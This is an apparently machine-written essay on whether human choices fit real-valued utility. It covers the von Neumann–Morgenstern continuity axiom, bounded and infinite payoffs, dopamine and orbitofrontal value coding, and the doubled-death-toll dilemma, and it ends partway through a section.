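# Do people respond to infinite payoffs? Human reward, choice and real-valued utility

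## Real-valued utility and four kinds of extreme payoff

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on her choices. Its standard form, expected utility theory, assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and ranks uncertain options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Economists use the theory to describe and predict behaviour, and many philosophers treat it as an account of rational choice. Both use real numbers, none of which is infinite, so the theory cannot represent a good that is worth more than every finite quantity of some other good. Several religions promise such a good, and many people talk about human life as if it were one. Whether anyone actually chooses as if a good had such value is partly an empirical question.

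### Expected utility

Take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A walker has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and she puts the probability of rain at 0.6. She values staying dry with her hands free at 10, staying dry with an umbrella to lug around at 5, and getting wet at 0. If she takes the umbrella she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, she gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take it. In general, the expected utility of an act is

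EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

If the three numbers are instead 8, 4 and 2, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The order of preference is therefore not enough to determine what the walker should do. The numbers also have to show how much better one outcome is than another, and it isn't obvious where that information could come from.

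The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure utility using gambles, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern later did the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and are offered a lottery that sends you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, or 4 if they are assigned 1 and 5. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful.

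### The four axioms

The holiday method takes for granted that people rank lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's contribution, in 1944, was to replace that assumption with conditions on preference alone. There are four:

- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
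- **Independence.** If she likes A at least as much as B, then she likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C". The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, in her eyes, as B.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. Any other such function has the form a·u + b, with a > 0, so the zero and unit are again arbitrary.

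Each axiom has its critics, and people do not reliably obey them. The most famous counterexample is to independence and comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so under independence anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 should also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400. People can depart from expected utility theory over a few thousand dollars, so a departure alone is poor evidence that they value anything infinitely.

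### What the continuity axiom forbids

Continuity is the axiom that rules out infinite value. Formally: if A ≻ B ≻ C, where ≻ means "is better than, for this agent", then there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 such that

p·A + (1 − p)·C ∼ B,

where ∼ means that she is indifferent. Many writers call this the Archimedean axiom, after the property of real numbers that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, uses a version with two probabilities. One is high enough that the gamble beats B, and the other is low enough that B beats the gamble. Given the other axioms the two versions come to the same thing.

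Let C be death, B your present situation and A your present situation with ten dollars more. By continuity there is some risk of death, perhaps a fantastically small one, that you would run for the ten dollars. If utilities are real numbers this follows from a line of algebra, since the balancing probability is

p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

If u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0 and u(C) = −1,000,000, the acceptable risk of death, 1 − p, is one in 1,000,001. If death is a billion times worse, the acceptable risk is about a billion times smaller, but it stays above zero as long as u(C) is finite. If death is infinitely bad, any gamble with a non-zero chance of death is also infinitely bad, and therefore worse than B. With no chance of death, the gamble is the same as A, which is better than B. No value of p makes the gamble exactly as good as B, so none satisfies the axiom.

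This can seem unreasonable. The online essay *VNM expected utility theory* gives the harshest version: if you prefer green socks to red ones, you must be willing to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green. The essay does not accept that rationality requires this, but it considers the axiom less limiting in practice than it sounds. The usual reply is that people cross streets to pick up dropped banknotes, despite a small risk of being killed. Whether they still accept such risks when told about them is an experimental question, taken up later.

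Fishburn explains that the axiom prevents one prospect from being infinitely preferred to another. He grants it a degree of common sense, but calls it "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than to any intuitive idea of rationality. When the axiom fails, some things have no fair price, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe in *When No Price Is Right*. If an agent would pay any finite sum for an item and refuse any finite sum to part with it, no dollar amount would make her indifferent between the item and the money.

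### Bounded, unbounded, infinite, lexical

People often confuse several claims about very large payoffs. It helps to consider a single good, such as further years of happy life, and ask what someone would give up for a chance of more.

*Bounded utility* has a finite ceiling and a finite floor. Because of the ceiling, once the probability of a prize is low enough, no increase in the prize can make up for it. Suppose that Ann values n further years of life at 1 − 1/2ⁿ. One year is then worth 0.5, two years 0.75, and ten years about 0.999. More years are always better for her, but no number of years is worth 1. Now suppose she must choose between one year for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a longer life and a 90% chance of immediate death, which she values at 0. The gamble is worth less than 0.1 to her however long that life is, so she turns it down even for a trillion years.

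With *unbounded utility*, every outcome has a finite value, but there is no highest value or no lowest value. Ben counts each additional year as 1, however many he already has. He would give up a certain year for a 10% chance of more than ten years, or for a one-in-a-million chance of more than a million years. At any probability above zero, some prize is large enough for him to take the gamble. This has some alarming consequences, especially in gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, such as the St. Petersburg game. But because each outcome has a finite value, for any three outcomes there is a gamble between the best and the worst that Ben values the same as the middle one.

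Ann and Ben both satisfy continuity, and real numbers can represent either one's utilities. If psychologists found a ceiling on how much people can value anything, that would count against Ben's pattern but not against real-valued utility. Both patterns are consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, applied to gambles with finitely many prizes. A different set of axioms, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, does imply that utility is bounded. Another online essay, *Utility need not be bounded*, disputes how much this proves, because the argument is circular if someone adopts Savage's axioms for the bound they imply and has no other reason to believe in it.

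An *infinite payoff* is a single outcome worth more than any finite multiple of some ordinary good. The traditional example is eternal bliss, but an earthly one shows the structure better. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes a patient who will die within weeks without an operation. The operation might give her a long and happy life, or it might kill her on the table. Continuity requires some chance of success, perhaps one in a thousand or one in a billion, at which she is indifferent and below which she would rather have her few weeks. Lehmann asks us to imagine a patient who would have the operation at any chance of success above zero. She values the long life so much more that, given any chance of it, the difference between dying now and dying in three weeks doesn't matter to her. She has no such threshold, so no assignment of real numbers to the three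 outcomes reproduces her preferences.

*Lexical priority* means ranking by one good first and using a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the next. Suppose an official ranks policies by lives saved and considers the budget only when the lives are equal. If each policy is written as a pair, (lives, dollars), she prefers (1, 0) to (0, 10), and (0, 10) to (0, 0). A gamble that saves one life with probability p and otherwise does nothing has the expected value (p, 0), which she prefers to (0, 10) for every p above zero. No value of p makes her indifferent, so continuity fails. Lehmann gives a case in which the failure is harder to see, where the official chooses between a sure (1, 10) and a gamble between (2, 0) and (0, 0). She prefers the sure option if the chance of (2, 0) is one half or less, because at exactly one half the expected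 lives are equal and the ten dollars break the tie. She prefers the gamble at any chance above one half, so again no probability makes her indifferent.

Lexical priority and infinite payoffs overlap, since the official ranks one life above any sum of money. But the official still cares about money when the lives are equal, whereas Lehmann's agents may ignore the lesser good even when the greater good is equal. He imagines two lotteries with the same chance of a week in Hawaii, one of which also gives losers a free magazine. He defends a person who is indifferent between them because only Hawaii matters to her when she buys a ticket. Her indifference violates independence, which Lehmann's system allows because he weakens both independence and continuity. A lexical ranking keeps independence and gives up only continuity.

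Lexical rankings are awkward under risk. A moral theory might put an absolute ban on killing the innocent at the top of such a ranking. But many ordinary acts carry a tiny chance of killing an innocent person, and under the ranking that chance would decide nearly every choice.

### Infinite without being unbounded

Lehmann shows that an argument against unbounded utility does not necessarily defeat infinite utility. He criticises an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann, who held in *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977) that utility ought to be bounded. As Lehmann summarises it, if utility had no upper limit, then for any probability, such as one in a billion, some prize would be so good that you would give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, with death as the alternative. Aumann found it very hard to believe that any prize could be that good.

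Lehmann finds this convincing within limits. But Aumann's argument depends on a prize better than the long and happy life, and no such prize exists if that life is itself the infinite payoff and the best possible outcome. Nobody then has to trade it for a slim chance of something greater. The patient on the operating table values the long life infinitely more than a few extra weeks, and she can still think that it is the best thing that could happen to her, so that her scale has a top infinitely far above the outcomes lower down.

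A scale can also have no upper limit without containing an infinite value, as Ben's does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) makes the same distinction: a single outcome of infinite value violates continuity, while unbounded finite values cause problems when a gamble has infinitely many possible results. Evidence that people are averse to Ben's gambles therefore bears on whether their utility has an upper limit, but not directly on whether they would take the operation at any odds.

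### Signal, pleasure and utility

The words "reward" and "value" refer to at least three different things, and people arguing about infinite payoffs often slip from one to another.

A *reward signal* indicates how good an outcome was and drives learning. It can be activity in the brain or a number that engineers feed to a learning machine. It is a physical quantity that someone could, in principle, record with an electrode or read from a computer's memory.

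*Pleasure* is how an outcome feels. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick meant pleasure or happiness by "utility", and many people still understand the word that way.

*Utility* in the modern sense is any set of numbers that reproduces an agent's preferences among gambles. The older sense caused years of confusion after 1944, as Fishburn recounts, and several writers wished that von Neumann and Morgenstern had chosen another word. Fishburn illustrates the difference by asking which sum has a utility halfway between those of $0 and $100. In the older sense, it is the amount x for which you prefer $100 to x exactly as strongly as you prefer x to $0. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, it is the amount you would like exactly as much as a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Someone could consistently answer $45 in the first sense and $30 in the second.

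Realists and formalists still disagree about whether modern utility numbers represent anything in the mind. Realists think they correspond to something like strength of desire, while formalists, who include many economists, treat them as only a convenient summary of preferences. On either view, utility can differ from both the brain's reward signal and the feeling of pleasure. A parent who would die to save her child gives the child's survival a very high utility, although she will not be alive to feel pleasure at it or have any brain activity in response. A limit on how fast neurons can fire therefore does not by itself show that utility has a limit. Similarly, a believer who says heaven would feel infinitely good is describing a feeling. To learn whether heaven has infinite utility for him, we would need to know what he would give up for a small chance of it.

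The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so saying that an outcome has a utility of a million means nothing until someone fixes the scale. Whether an agent's utility has a ceiling doesn't depend on that choice, because multiplying every value by a positive number and adding a constant can move a ceiling but can't create or remove one.

### The descriptive and the normative question

Expected utility theory can describe how people choose or set a standard for how they should choose, and it can fail at either one without failing at the other. Psychologists have documented many situations in which the theory predicts people's choices wrongly, but this does not settle whether those people chose well.

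The descriptive question about extreme payoffs is whether human choices fit real-valued utility. If they do, then given a good outcome, a bad one and one in between, there is always some chance of the good outcome at which people would be indifferent between the gamble and the sure thing. Choices would not fit if people refused to exchange some goods or harms at any odds. *The Archimedean axiom*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, lists some things that could stop the axiom from holding: extreme fear, an extreme attachment to a symbol, or a refusal on principle to trade in chances at all. These are psychological conditions, so we can look for them in people.

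The normative question is whether an agent who accepts no exchange has made a mistake. Lehmann thinks his patient has not, or at least that nobody can dismiss her outright as irrational, and he doesn't object to a patient who does have a threshold. Someone who defends continuity as a rule of reason has to explain why a dying woman who would take the operation at any odds is irrational.

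## Whether limited reward signals in the brain limit what people can value

One possible answer to the descriptive question is that people cannot respond to infinite payoffs because the brain's signals are limited. A neuron can fire only so fast, and the brain can release only so much of any chemical transmitter. If the brain uses firing rates and transmitter levels to represent value, nothing can be worth more to a person than her neurons can register. Her utility would then be bounded, like Ann's and unlike Ben's.

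Readers of *Against Discount Rates* (2008), a post by the rationality and AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised the question of whether human utility has a ceiling. The post argues that well-being does not count for less merely because it lies in the future. One reader remarked that an AI would need some sort of bounded utility function. Yudkowsky replied that nobody with an unbounded utility function should build an AI with a bounded one, and another reader asked why he assumed that any human's utility was unbounded.

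The argument from biology is meant to show that it isn't:

1. The brain represents how much a person values an outcome by the firing rates of neurons, or by the levels of transmitters such as dopamine.
2. Firing rates and transmitter levels have a maximum.
3. So there is a maximum to how much a person can value anything.

On this view a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 different values, would be enough to record what any outcome is worth to anybody.

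The second step is hard to dispute, but the conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a given level of activity always stands for the same amount of value. A voltmeter's needle may travel only a few centimetres, but changing the meter's range lets it measure either a torch battery or the mains. If the brain's signals work like that, the maximum firing rate tells us little about how much value they can represent. So we need to know what the signals stand for and whether their scale stays fixed.

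### Dopamine and surprise

Dopamine is the obvious candidate for a value signal, because drugs that raise it are addictive and animals will work to stimulate the neurons that release it. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports that in monkeys, 75 to 80 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected drop of food or liquid with a burst of firing. The burst starts within a tenth of a second and lasts less than two tenths.

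These bursts do not track how good the reward is. They track a *prediction error*:

prediction error = reward received − reward predicted.

Dopamine neurons fire more than usual when a reward is better than predicted, less when it is worse, and at their usual rate when it is exactly as predicted. If a monkey gets the same amount of juice after the same cue every time, its dopamine neurons soon stop responding to the juice. The monkey still works for it, so the size of the response doesn't measure how much the monkey values the juice.

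A limited signal of this kind can work with a scale of value that has no upper limit. If someone's circumstances improve by the same amount every year, always slightly more than she expected, she gets the same modest burst each time. The size of the burst doesn't limit how much her circumstances can improve in total.

However, neurons must also store the prediction. In Schultz's account, higher brain centres hold the predictions and lower centres compute the difference between predicted and actual reward. A prediction-error signal therefore shows that the maximum firing rate of dopamine neurons is the wrong place to look for a ceiling on value, but it leaves open whether the neurons that store predictions impose one.

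Dopamine neurons are also an odd basis for a ceiling on utility because they have about five times as much room to signal delight as disappointment. They fire slowly to begin with, and their firing cannot fall below zero. If the range of the signal fixed the range of utility, the worst thing that could happen to a person would be about a fifth as bad as the best thing would be good, and hardly anyone chooses as if that were true. Someone could answer that other neurons deal with bad outcomes, and Schultz does find that most dopamine neurons either don't respond to unpleasant events, such as a puff of air, or fire less. But that reply requires an explanation of how several limited signals combine into one utility, so a maximum value no longer follows directly from a maximum firing rate.

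### Utility measured in juice

Prediction errors might still be measured in millilitres of juice rather than in utility. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, tested this by measuring two monkeys' utility for juice and then recording from their dopamine neurons.

They measured utility much as in the holiday example. A monkey chose between a safe amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts, and the researchers varied the safe amount until the monkey chose each option half the time. On one day, 0.76 ml for certain was as good as an even chance of 0.1 ml or 1.2 ml. If 0.1 ml has a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5. The researchers then used 0.76 ml as a prize in two more gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and continued until they could draw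 a utility curve.

The curve grew steeper over small amounts, was straight over medium amounts and flattened over large ones. Both monkeys therefore preferred to gamble when rewards were small and chose the safe option when they were large. The curve also predicted how they valued 12 gambles that the researchers had not used to draw it.

The team then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons, 52 in one monkey and 31 in the other, in a task without choices. A cue showed which of three gambles the monkey faced: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, or 0.9 or 1.2 ml. In each gamble, the better outcome was 0.15 ml above the average. The response to winning the middle gamble was about twice as strong as the other two, with an effect size of 1.4 against 0.7 for the small gamble and 0.6 for the large one, whereas neurons that registered only volume should have responded equally to all three wins. The middle gamble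 lies where the utility curve is steepest, so 0.15 ml adds the most utility there. The response followed *marginal utility*, the economists' term for the utility added by one more unit.

The monkeys' choices gave 1.2 ml of juice a higher utility than 0.8 ml, but 1.2 ml produced a weaker dopamine response. So a stronger dopamine response does not mean a more valuable outcome. The result supports half of the biological argument, since it ties a reward signal to utility in the modern, choice-based sense, but it undercuts the other half because the signal follows differences in utility, not its level. The evidence is weaker for disappointments. Across each monkey's neurons, the dip in firing after the smaller outcome showed no significant relation to utility, perhaps because firing had so little room to fall.

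Later work in monkeys also links dopamine to subjective value. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* (2024), monkeys bid different amounts for the same quantity of juice from one trial to the next. One neuron responded more strongly to the cue for the middle quantity when the monkey bid more. The pattern was weaker in other cases, and for the largest quantity in one monkey it was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

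The researchers set the top of the juice curve at 1 and assigned that value to the largest amount they tested, 1.2 ml. The curve would have its highest point there however much the monkeys valued larger amounts, so its flattening doesn't show that value was approaching a ceiling.

A second experiment gives more reason to doubt that the flattening is a ceiling. *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* (Bujold, Seak and colleagues, 2021) measured utility in two monkeys over a smaller range, from nothing to 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice. These monkeys also gambled for small amounts and played safe with large ones, so the curve had already flattened by 0.5 ml. When Stauffer and colleagues tested their own monkeys separately on amounts up to 0.5 ml, the curve only grew steeper, and they concluded that its overall shape did not come from rescaling around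 the average reward. The two pairs of monkeys had different training, and the procedures differed, so the disagreement proves little about either pair. But if the curve can flatten at 0.5 ml in one experiment and at more than twice that in another, flattening is poor evidence of a fixed limit on how much monkeys can value juice.

### Neurons that adjust to what is on offer

Dopamine neurons also change their scale. Schultz describes an experiment, published with Philippe Tobler in 2005, in which different pictures announced different pairs of equally likely rewards. Receiving the larger reward of each pair produced the same response every time, even when one such reward was ten times another. The responses matched the prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the rewards that the picture announced:

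response ∝ (reward received − reward predicted) / standard deviation.

When two rewards are equally likely, the larger one is always exactly one standard deviation above the mean. A gamble between nothing and $10 has a mean of $5 and a standard deviation of $5, so a win is 5/5 = 1 standard deviation above the mean. The same is true of a gamble between nothing and $10 million. A neuron that encoded rewards as standard deviations from the mean would stay within its firing range for these gambles, however high the stakes.

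This does not fully agree with the later juice experiment. If the neurons rescaled completely in units of utility, winning should have produced the same response in all three gambles that Stauffer and colleagues used, because the middle gamble, which had the largest error in utility, also had the largest spread. Since the responses differed, either the rescaling is only partial or it works on physical amounts, and in both cases a particular firing rate has no single fixed meaning.

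The orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, is a better starting point than dopamine for defending the saturation argument, because the premise that the brain represents value looks more secure there. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) sets out the theory that this region represents the values of the options in a choice. For example, neurons there respond to an odour associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. For people, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) locates the representation of reward value in the middle part of the same region.

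But these neurons adjust their scale as well. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex that respond to the value of an offer adapt to the range of values available at the time. When the range is wide, each additional unit of value changes the firing rate by less. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, including Padoa-Schioppa, examined whether this adaptation benefits the animal. They defined a code as optimal if it yields the highest expected payoff. The cells' responses were nearly linear even in conditions where a nonlinear response would have been optimal.

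*Deficits in context-dependent adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia* (2016) gives a simple reason for the adaptation. A neuron has a limited range and some imprecision, while the rewards of daily life have no obvious limit. If the neuron reserved its range for every possible reward, it could distinguish only rewards that were far apart. Recruiting more neurons for larger rewards would help a little, but each neuron would still blur small differences. It is therefore better for the neuron to use its whole range for the rewards currently available. The saturation argument starts from the same limits, but the conclusion here is different: because firing rates have a maximum, the brain has to keep changing what they represent.

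Brain imaging shows something similar in people, though it measures blood oxygen rather than neurons firing. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (2017) compared rewards with standard deviations of 5, 10 and 15. Among volunteers who had taken a placebo, activity in the midbrain and the ventral striatum, one of the main targets of dopamine, rose more steeply with the prediction error when the standard deviation was 5 than when it was 10 or 15. The same researchers had found this before in a separate group. When they pooled all of their volunteers, including those who had not taken the placebo, the effect was no longer significant. *Adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia, its change over time* (2024) also describes steeper responses when the range of rewards is narrow than when it is wide, and gives the example of someone who is happy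 with their salary until they find out what a colleague earns.

A related idea is *divisive normalisation*, in which the brain divides the value of an option by some measure of the surrounding values. In one version, the divisor is an average of past rewards that gives more weight to recent ones. An option worth 10 after an average of 5 then gets the same response as an option worth 1,000 after an average of 500. Neurons that work this way should respond more strongly after a trial without a reward than after a trial with one. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* (2021) found this pattern in about 15 per cent of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a share close to earlier findings in monkeys. The evidence is therefore for a minority of cells there, and the rest might track value on a steadier scale.

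### Compressing a scale and rescaling it

Suppose that Ben's brain has to fit his unlimited utilities into a range between 0 and 1. One way to do it is to code a utility of x as

x / (1 + x).

Ben values ten years of life at 10, which the code converts to 10/11, or 0.909. A hundred years become 0.990 and a million years 0.999999. The code never reaches 1, and more years always get a higher number, so comparing the numbers gives the right choice between any two certain outcomes. A limited signal can therefore represent an unlimited scale, which might seem to refute the saturation argument.

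Suppose Ben can choose between ten years of life for certain and a gamble with an even chance of a hundred years or immediate death, which he values at 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, so he should take it over the sure ten years. But if his brain averages the coded values, the gamble comes to 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495, well below the 0.909 for the sure ten years. Even a single sure year, with a code of 0.5, beats an even chance of a life of any length. Ben therefore has bounded utility if his brain compresses his utilities before averaging them.

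As in the example of the walker's umbrella, how gambles rank depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Replacing x with x/(1 + x) preserves the order but shrinks the gap between 10 and 100 far more than the gap between 0 and 10.

Ben's brain could avoid the mistake by undoing the compression before averaging, converting each code y back to a utility of y/(1 − y). This works if the code is perfectly precise, but no neuron's code is. The 16-bit number from the saturation argument has 65,536 evenly spaced levels. If each code is rounded down to the nearest level, whole-number utilities stay distinct up to 255, but 255 and 256 share a level. All utilities from 65,535 upwards share the top level, so no decoding can recover which one it was. The saturation argument is therefore right that a fixed code with a limited number of levels has a ceiling.

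Rescaling works differently. Suppose the brain first notes the lowest and highest utilities on offer and then codes each outcome by its position between them:

(x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

In Ben's choice, the lowest outcome is 0 years and the highest is 100. The sure ten years get a value of 0.1 and the gamble gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so he takes the gamble, as he should. The same method would still rank the options correctly if the best prize were a million years, because within any one choice it only changes the zero and the unit, which expected utility theory allows. Rustichini and colleagues found responses close to a straight line, which matters because a straight line whose slope adjusts to the range preserves the ranking of gambles, while a curve generally does not. Divisive normalisation can preserve the ranking or distort it, depending on the divisor. Dividing every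 option by the same average of past rewards only changes the unit, so the ranking is preserved. Dividing each option by a sum that includes the option itself gives curves like x/(1 + x), which lead to the same errors under risk.

Rescaling to a wider range makes a neuron's signal less precise. If a neuron can distinguish 50 levels and the offers run from 0 to 10, each level covers 0.2. If they run from 0 to 1,000, each level covers 20, and a good worth 10 becomes indistinguishable from nothing. The brain also has to remember the range, or it will confuse the best option in a poor setting with the best option in a rich one. Neurons have to store that range too, and if they store it on a fixed scale, it will also have a ceiling, though possibly one far above any stakes the brain would meet in practice.

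Because of this lost precision, someone with a large enough prize in view might treat lesser goods as worthless, as Lehmann's lottery player does with the free magazine when there is a chance of a week in Hawaii. To an observer she would seem to value the prize infinitely, when she had only lost the ability to notice small things beside it. This is a conjecture from the arithmetic, not a finding, but it means that limited neurons do not only make people behave as if their utility were bounded. If the prize were truly infinite, the range would be infinite too, and every finite good would get a code of zero. The signal would still not distinguish that prize from an enormous finite one.

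### Why feelings might be limited

Economists have asked what shape a limited scale of feeling should take if it evolved by natural selection. In 2001, Arthur Robson considered an animal that repeatedly chooses between two options drawn at random from its surroundings. It can tell only a limited number of levels apart, and if both options fall within the same level, it picks at random. It makes the fewest mistakes if its levels are closest together where options are most common.

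Suppose 90 per cent of the options an animal meets are worth between 0 and 10 units of food, and the other 10 per cent are worth between 10 and 100, spread evenly within each range. If the animal's reward signal has 100 levels, Robson's rule places about 90 of them below 10 units and only 10 above. The animal can then detect differences of about 0.11 units between options in the lower range, but differences in the upper range must be about 9 units for it to detect them.

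Nick Netzer pointed out in 2009 that some mistakes lose more food than others. An animal that picks the worse of two feasts can lose several units, while one that picks the worse of two ordinary meals loses almost nothing. If selection minimises the food lost rather than the number of mistakes, the density of levels should be proportional to the frequency of options raised to the power 2/3. In the example, this puts about 68 levels below 10 units and 32 above, so the animal distinguishes feasts better than under Robson's rule, though still more coarsely than everyday meals.

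Luis Rayo and Gary Becker applied the same kind of reasoning to human happiness in 2007. They assumed that happiness has upper and lower limits and that people cannot tell two very similar feelings apart. Under these assumptions, the best design is for happiness to change sharply with outcomes near what a person expects and very little with outcomes far from it. When her expectations rise, the range where happiness changes sharply moves up with them. This would explain why people get used to good fortune and why they compare themselves with their neighbours.

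Under these models, it would be unsurprising if the thought of a million years of bliss moved people little more than the thought of a thousand. Our ancestors could never get either, so they would have gained nothing from using part of the scale to tell them apart. But the models are not evidence that the scale is limited, because they assume that it is and derive the rest. They also assume that an animal chooses by its feelings alone. If it does, and the range of those feelings is fixed, its choices would show a ceiling, but people may not always choose this way.

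### From signals to choices

Reward signals almost certainly have a maximum at any moment. Feelings probably do too, if their intensity depends on the activity of a limited number of neurons, although none of these experiments measured how pleasant anything felt. But a limit on intensity does not by itself limit the total over time. If a person can feel at most 10 units of pleasure in a day, then n days can contain 10n units. For a classical utilitarian, who adds up pleasure over time, the total therefore has no upper limit unless there is also a limit on how long she can live.

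Preferences can also persist after feelings fade. Someone who moves from a damp flat to a dry house may be elated for a month and then feel much as she did before, but she would still pay a good deal not to move back. Her elation was a response to the change, so its fading does not show that the house is no longer better than the flat.

People can choose by calculation as well as by how strongly they feel. An official comparing a vaccine that would save 10,000 lives with one that would save 100,000 can work out that the second saves ten times as many without feeling ten times as strongly about it. Most people understand the function f(x) = 3x, which has no highest value, although their brains are finite and they will only ever calculate it for a few numbers. In the same way, a person could follow the rule "choose the option that saves more lives on average" without being able to picture the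 lives.

Someone who thinks limited reward signals put a ceiling on value can reply that some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, and that the rule a person endorses may not be the one that governs her choices. The first point is true but weak, because the rule still applies to such numbers when someone refers to them indirectly, as in a choice between n deaths and a gamble on 2n where n is too large to write out. The second point is more serious, because people's stated concern often rises far less than the number of lives at stake, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. A bounded utility function would produce that pattern, but so would a brain that judges each case relative to what it has recently seen, with no fixed scale. Neural firing rates won't distinguish these explanations, so we have to look at how people choose.

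A finite brain also doesn't rule out infinite payoffs. The official who ranks lives above any sum of money only needs a rule to compare lives before money, not enormous numbers. Lehmann's patient can follow an even simpler rule. Either of them could store her priorities in far fewer than sixteen bits.

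## Unbounded stakes: doubled death tolls and the St. Petersburg game

In the discussion under *Against Discount Rates*, one reader tried to settle the matter with a hypothetical choice. An all-knowing being is about to kill either n people or 2n people, and you decide which. You ask what n is, and the being replies that it is a whole number that would take longer than your lifetime to define. The reader would still pick n, and presumably nearly everyone else would too.

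This answer shows only that more deaths are always worse. Ann would answer the same way, because she ranks more years of life above fewer even though her utility has a ceiling. So the reader changed the options. Now either n people die for certain, or 2n people die with probability 99.999% and nobody dies with probability 0.001%. If someone ranks gambles by expected utility and prefers the n certain deaths for every n, her utility has no floor.

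### What the dilemma requires

Let D(n) be the disutility of n deaths, meaning how bad the agent finds them, with D(0) = 0. The certain option has a disutility of D(n) and the gamble has an expected disutility of 0.99999 × D(2n). If she prefers the certain option, then

D(2n) > D(n) / 0.99999 ≈ 1.00001 × D(n).

Each doubling of the death toll must therefore make things worse by at least 0.001%. These increases compound, so after k doublings, D is more than 1.00001ᵏ times what it was. It at least doubles every 69,315 doublings and eventually passes any limit. Conversely, if D had a ceiling, some death toll n would bring it within 0.001% of that ceiling. Doubling the toll could then add almost nothing to D, so she would take the gamble for the slim chance that nobody dies.

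The proof is sound, but it requires very little concern about the number of deaths. Suppose D(n) = n^0.0000145. (The exponent must exceed 0.00001443, the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.99999.) This function is unbounded, and an agent who has it prefers the n certain deaths for every n. Yet as n goes from 1 to 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, D rises by less than 0.3%. This agent considers the death of all eight billion people on Earth about 0.03% worse than the death of one.

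People can also give the same answers for any number they will ever meet and still have a ceiling. Take

D(n) = n / (n + 8 billion),

which never reaches 1 and gets halfway there at eight billion deaths. Someone with this function prefers the certain n until n is about 400 trillion, some 50,000 times the population of the Earth. Only then does she switch to the gamble. In general, any finite list of answers that fits an unbounded D also fits one that stops rising after the largest number on the list, a difficulty that affects all evidence from choices.

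D must grow faster if the 2n deaths are less likely. If their probability is 90%, D must grow by more than a ninth at each doubling, so the death of all humanity must be at least 32 times as bad as one death. At 50%, D must more than double each time.

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested a choice of nearly this form. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 and to choose between a programme under which 400 would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The gamble was chosen by 78 per cent, which, taken at face value, means that D(600) is less than 1.5 times D(400). But when the same programmes were described to another group in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred to save 200 for certain, which would mean that D(600) is more than 1.5 times D(400). A 2014 replication across 36 samples found the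 same reversal at about half its original size. If the wording can reverse people's answers, we can't infer a single function D from them.

### Can a brain hold a value for every n?

The reader who had argued that the brain's signals saturate was not impressed by the dilemma. He replied that writing "n" in place of a number too long to take in only hides the problem. He also objected to extrapolating from a few small cases to infinity. Pain might seem proportional to the number of lashes at first, he argued, but it stops being so if the whipping goes on.

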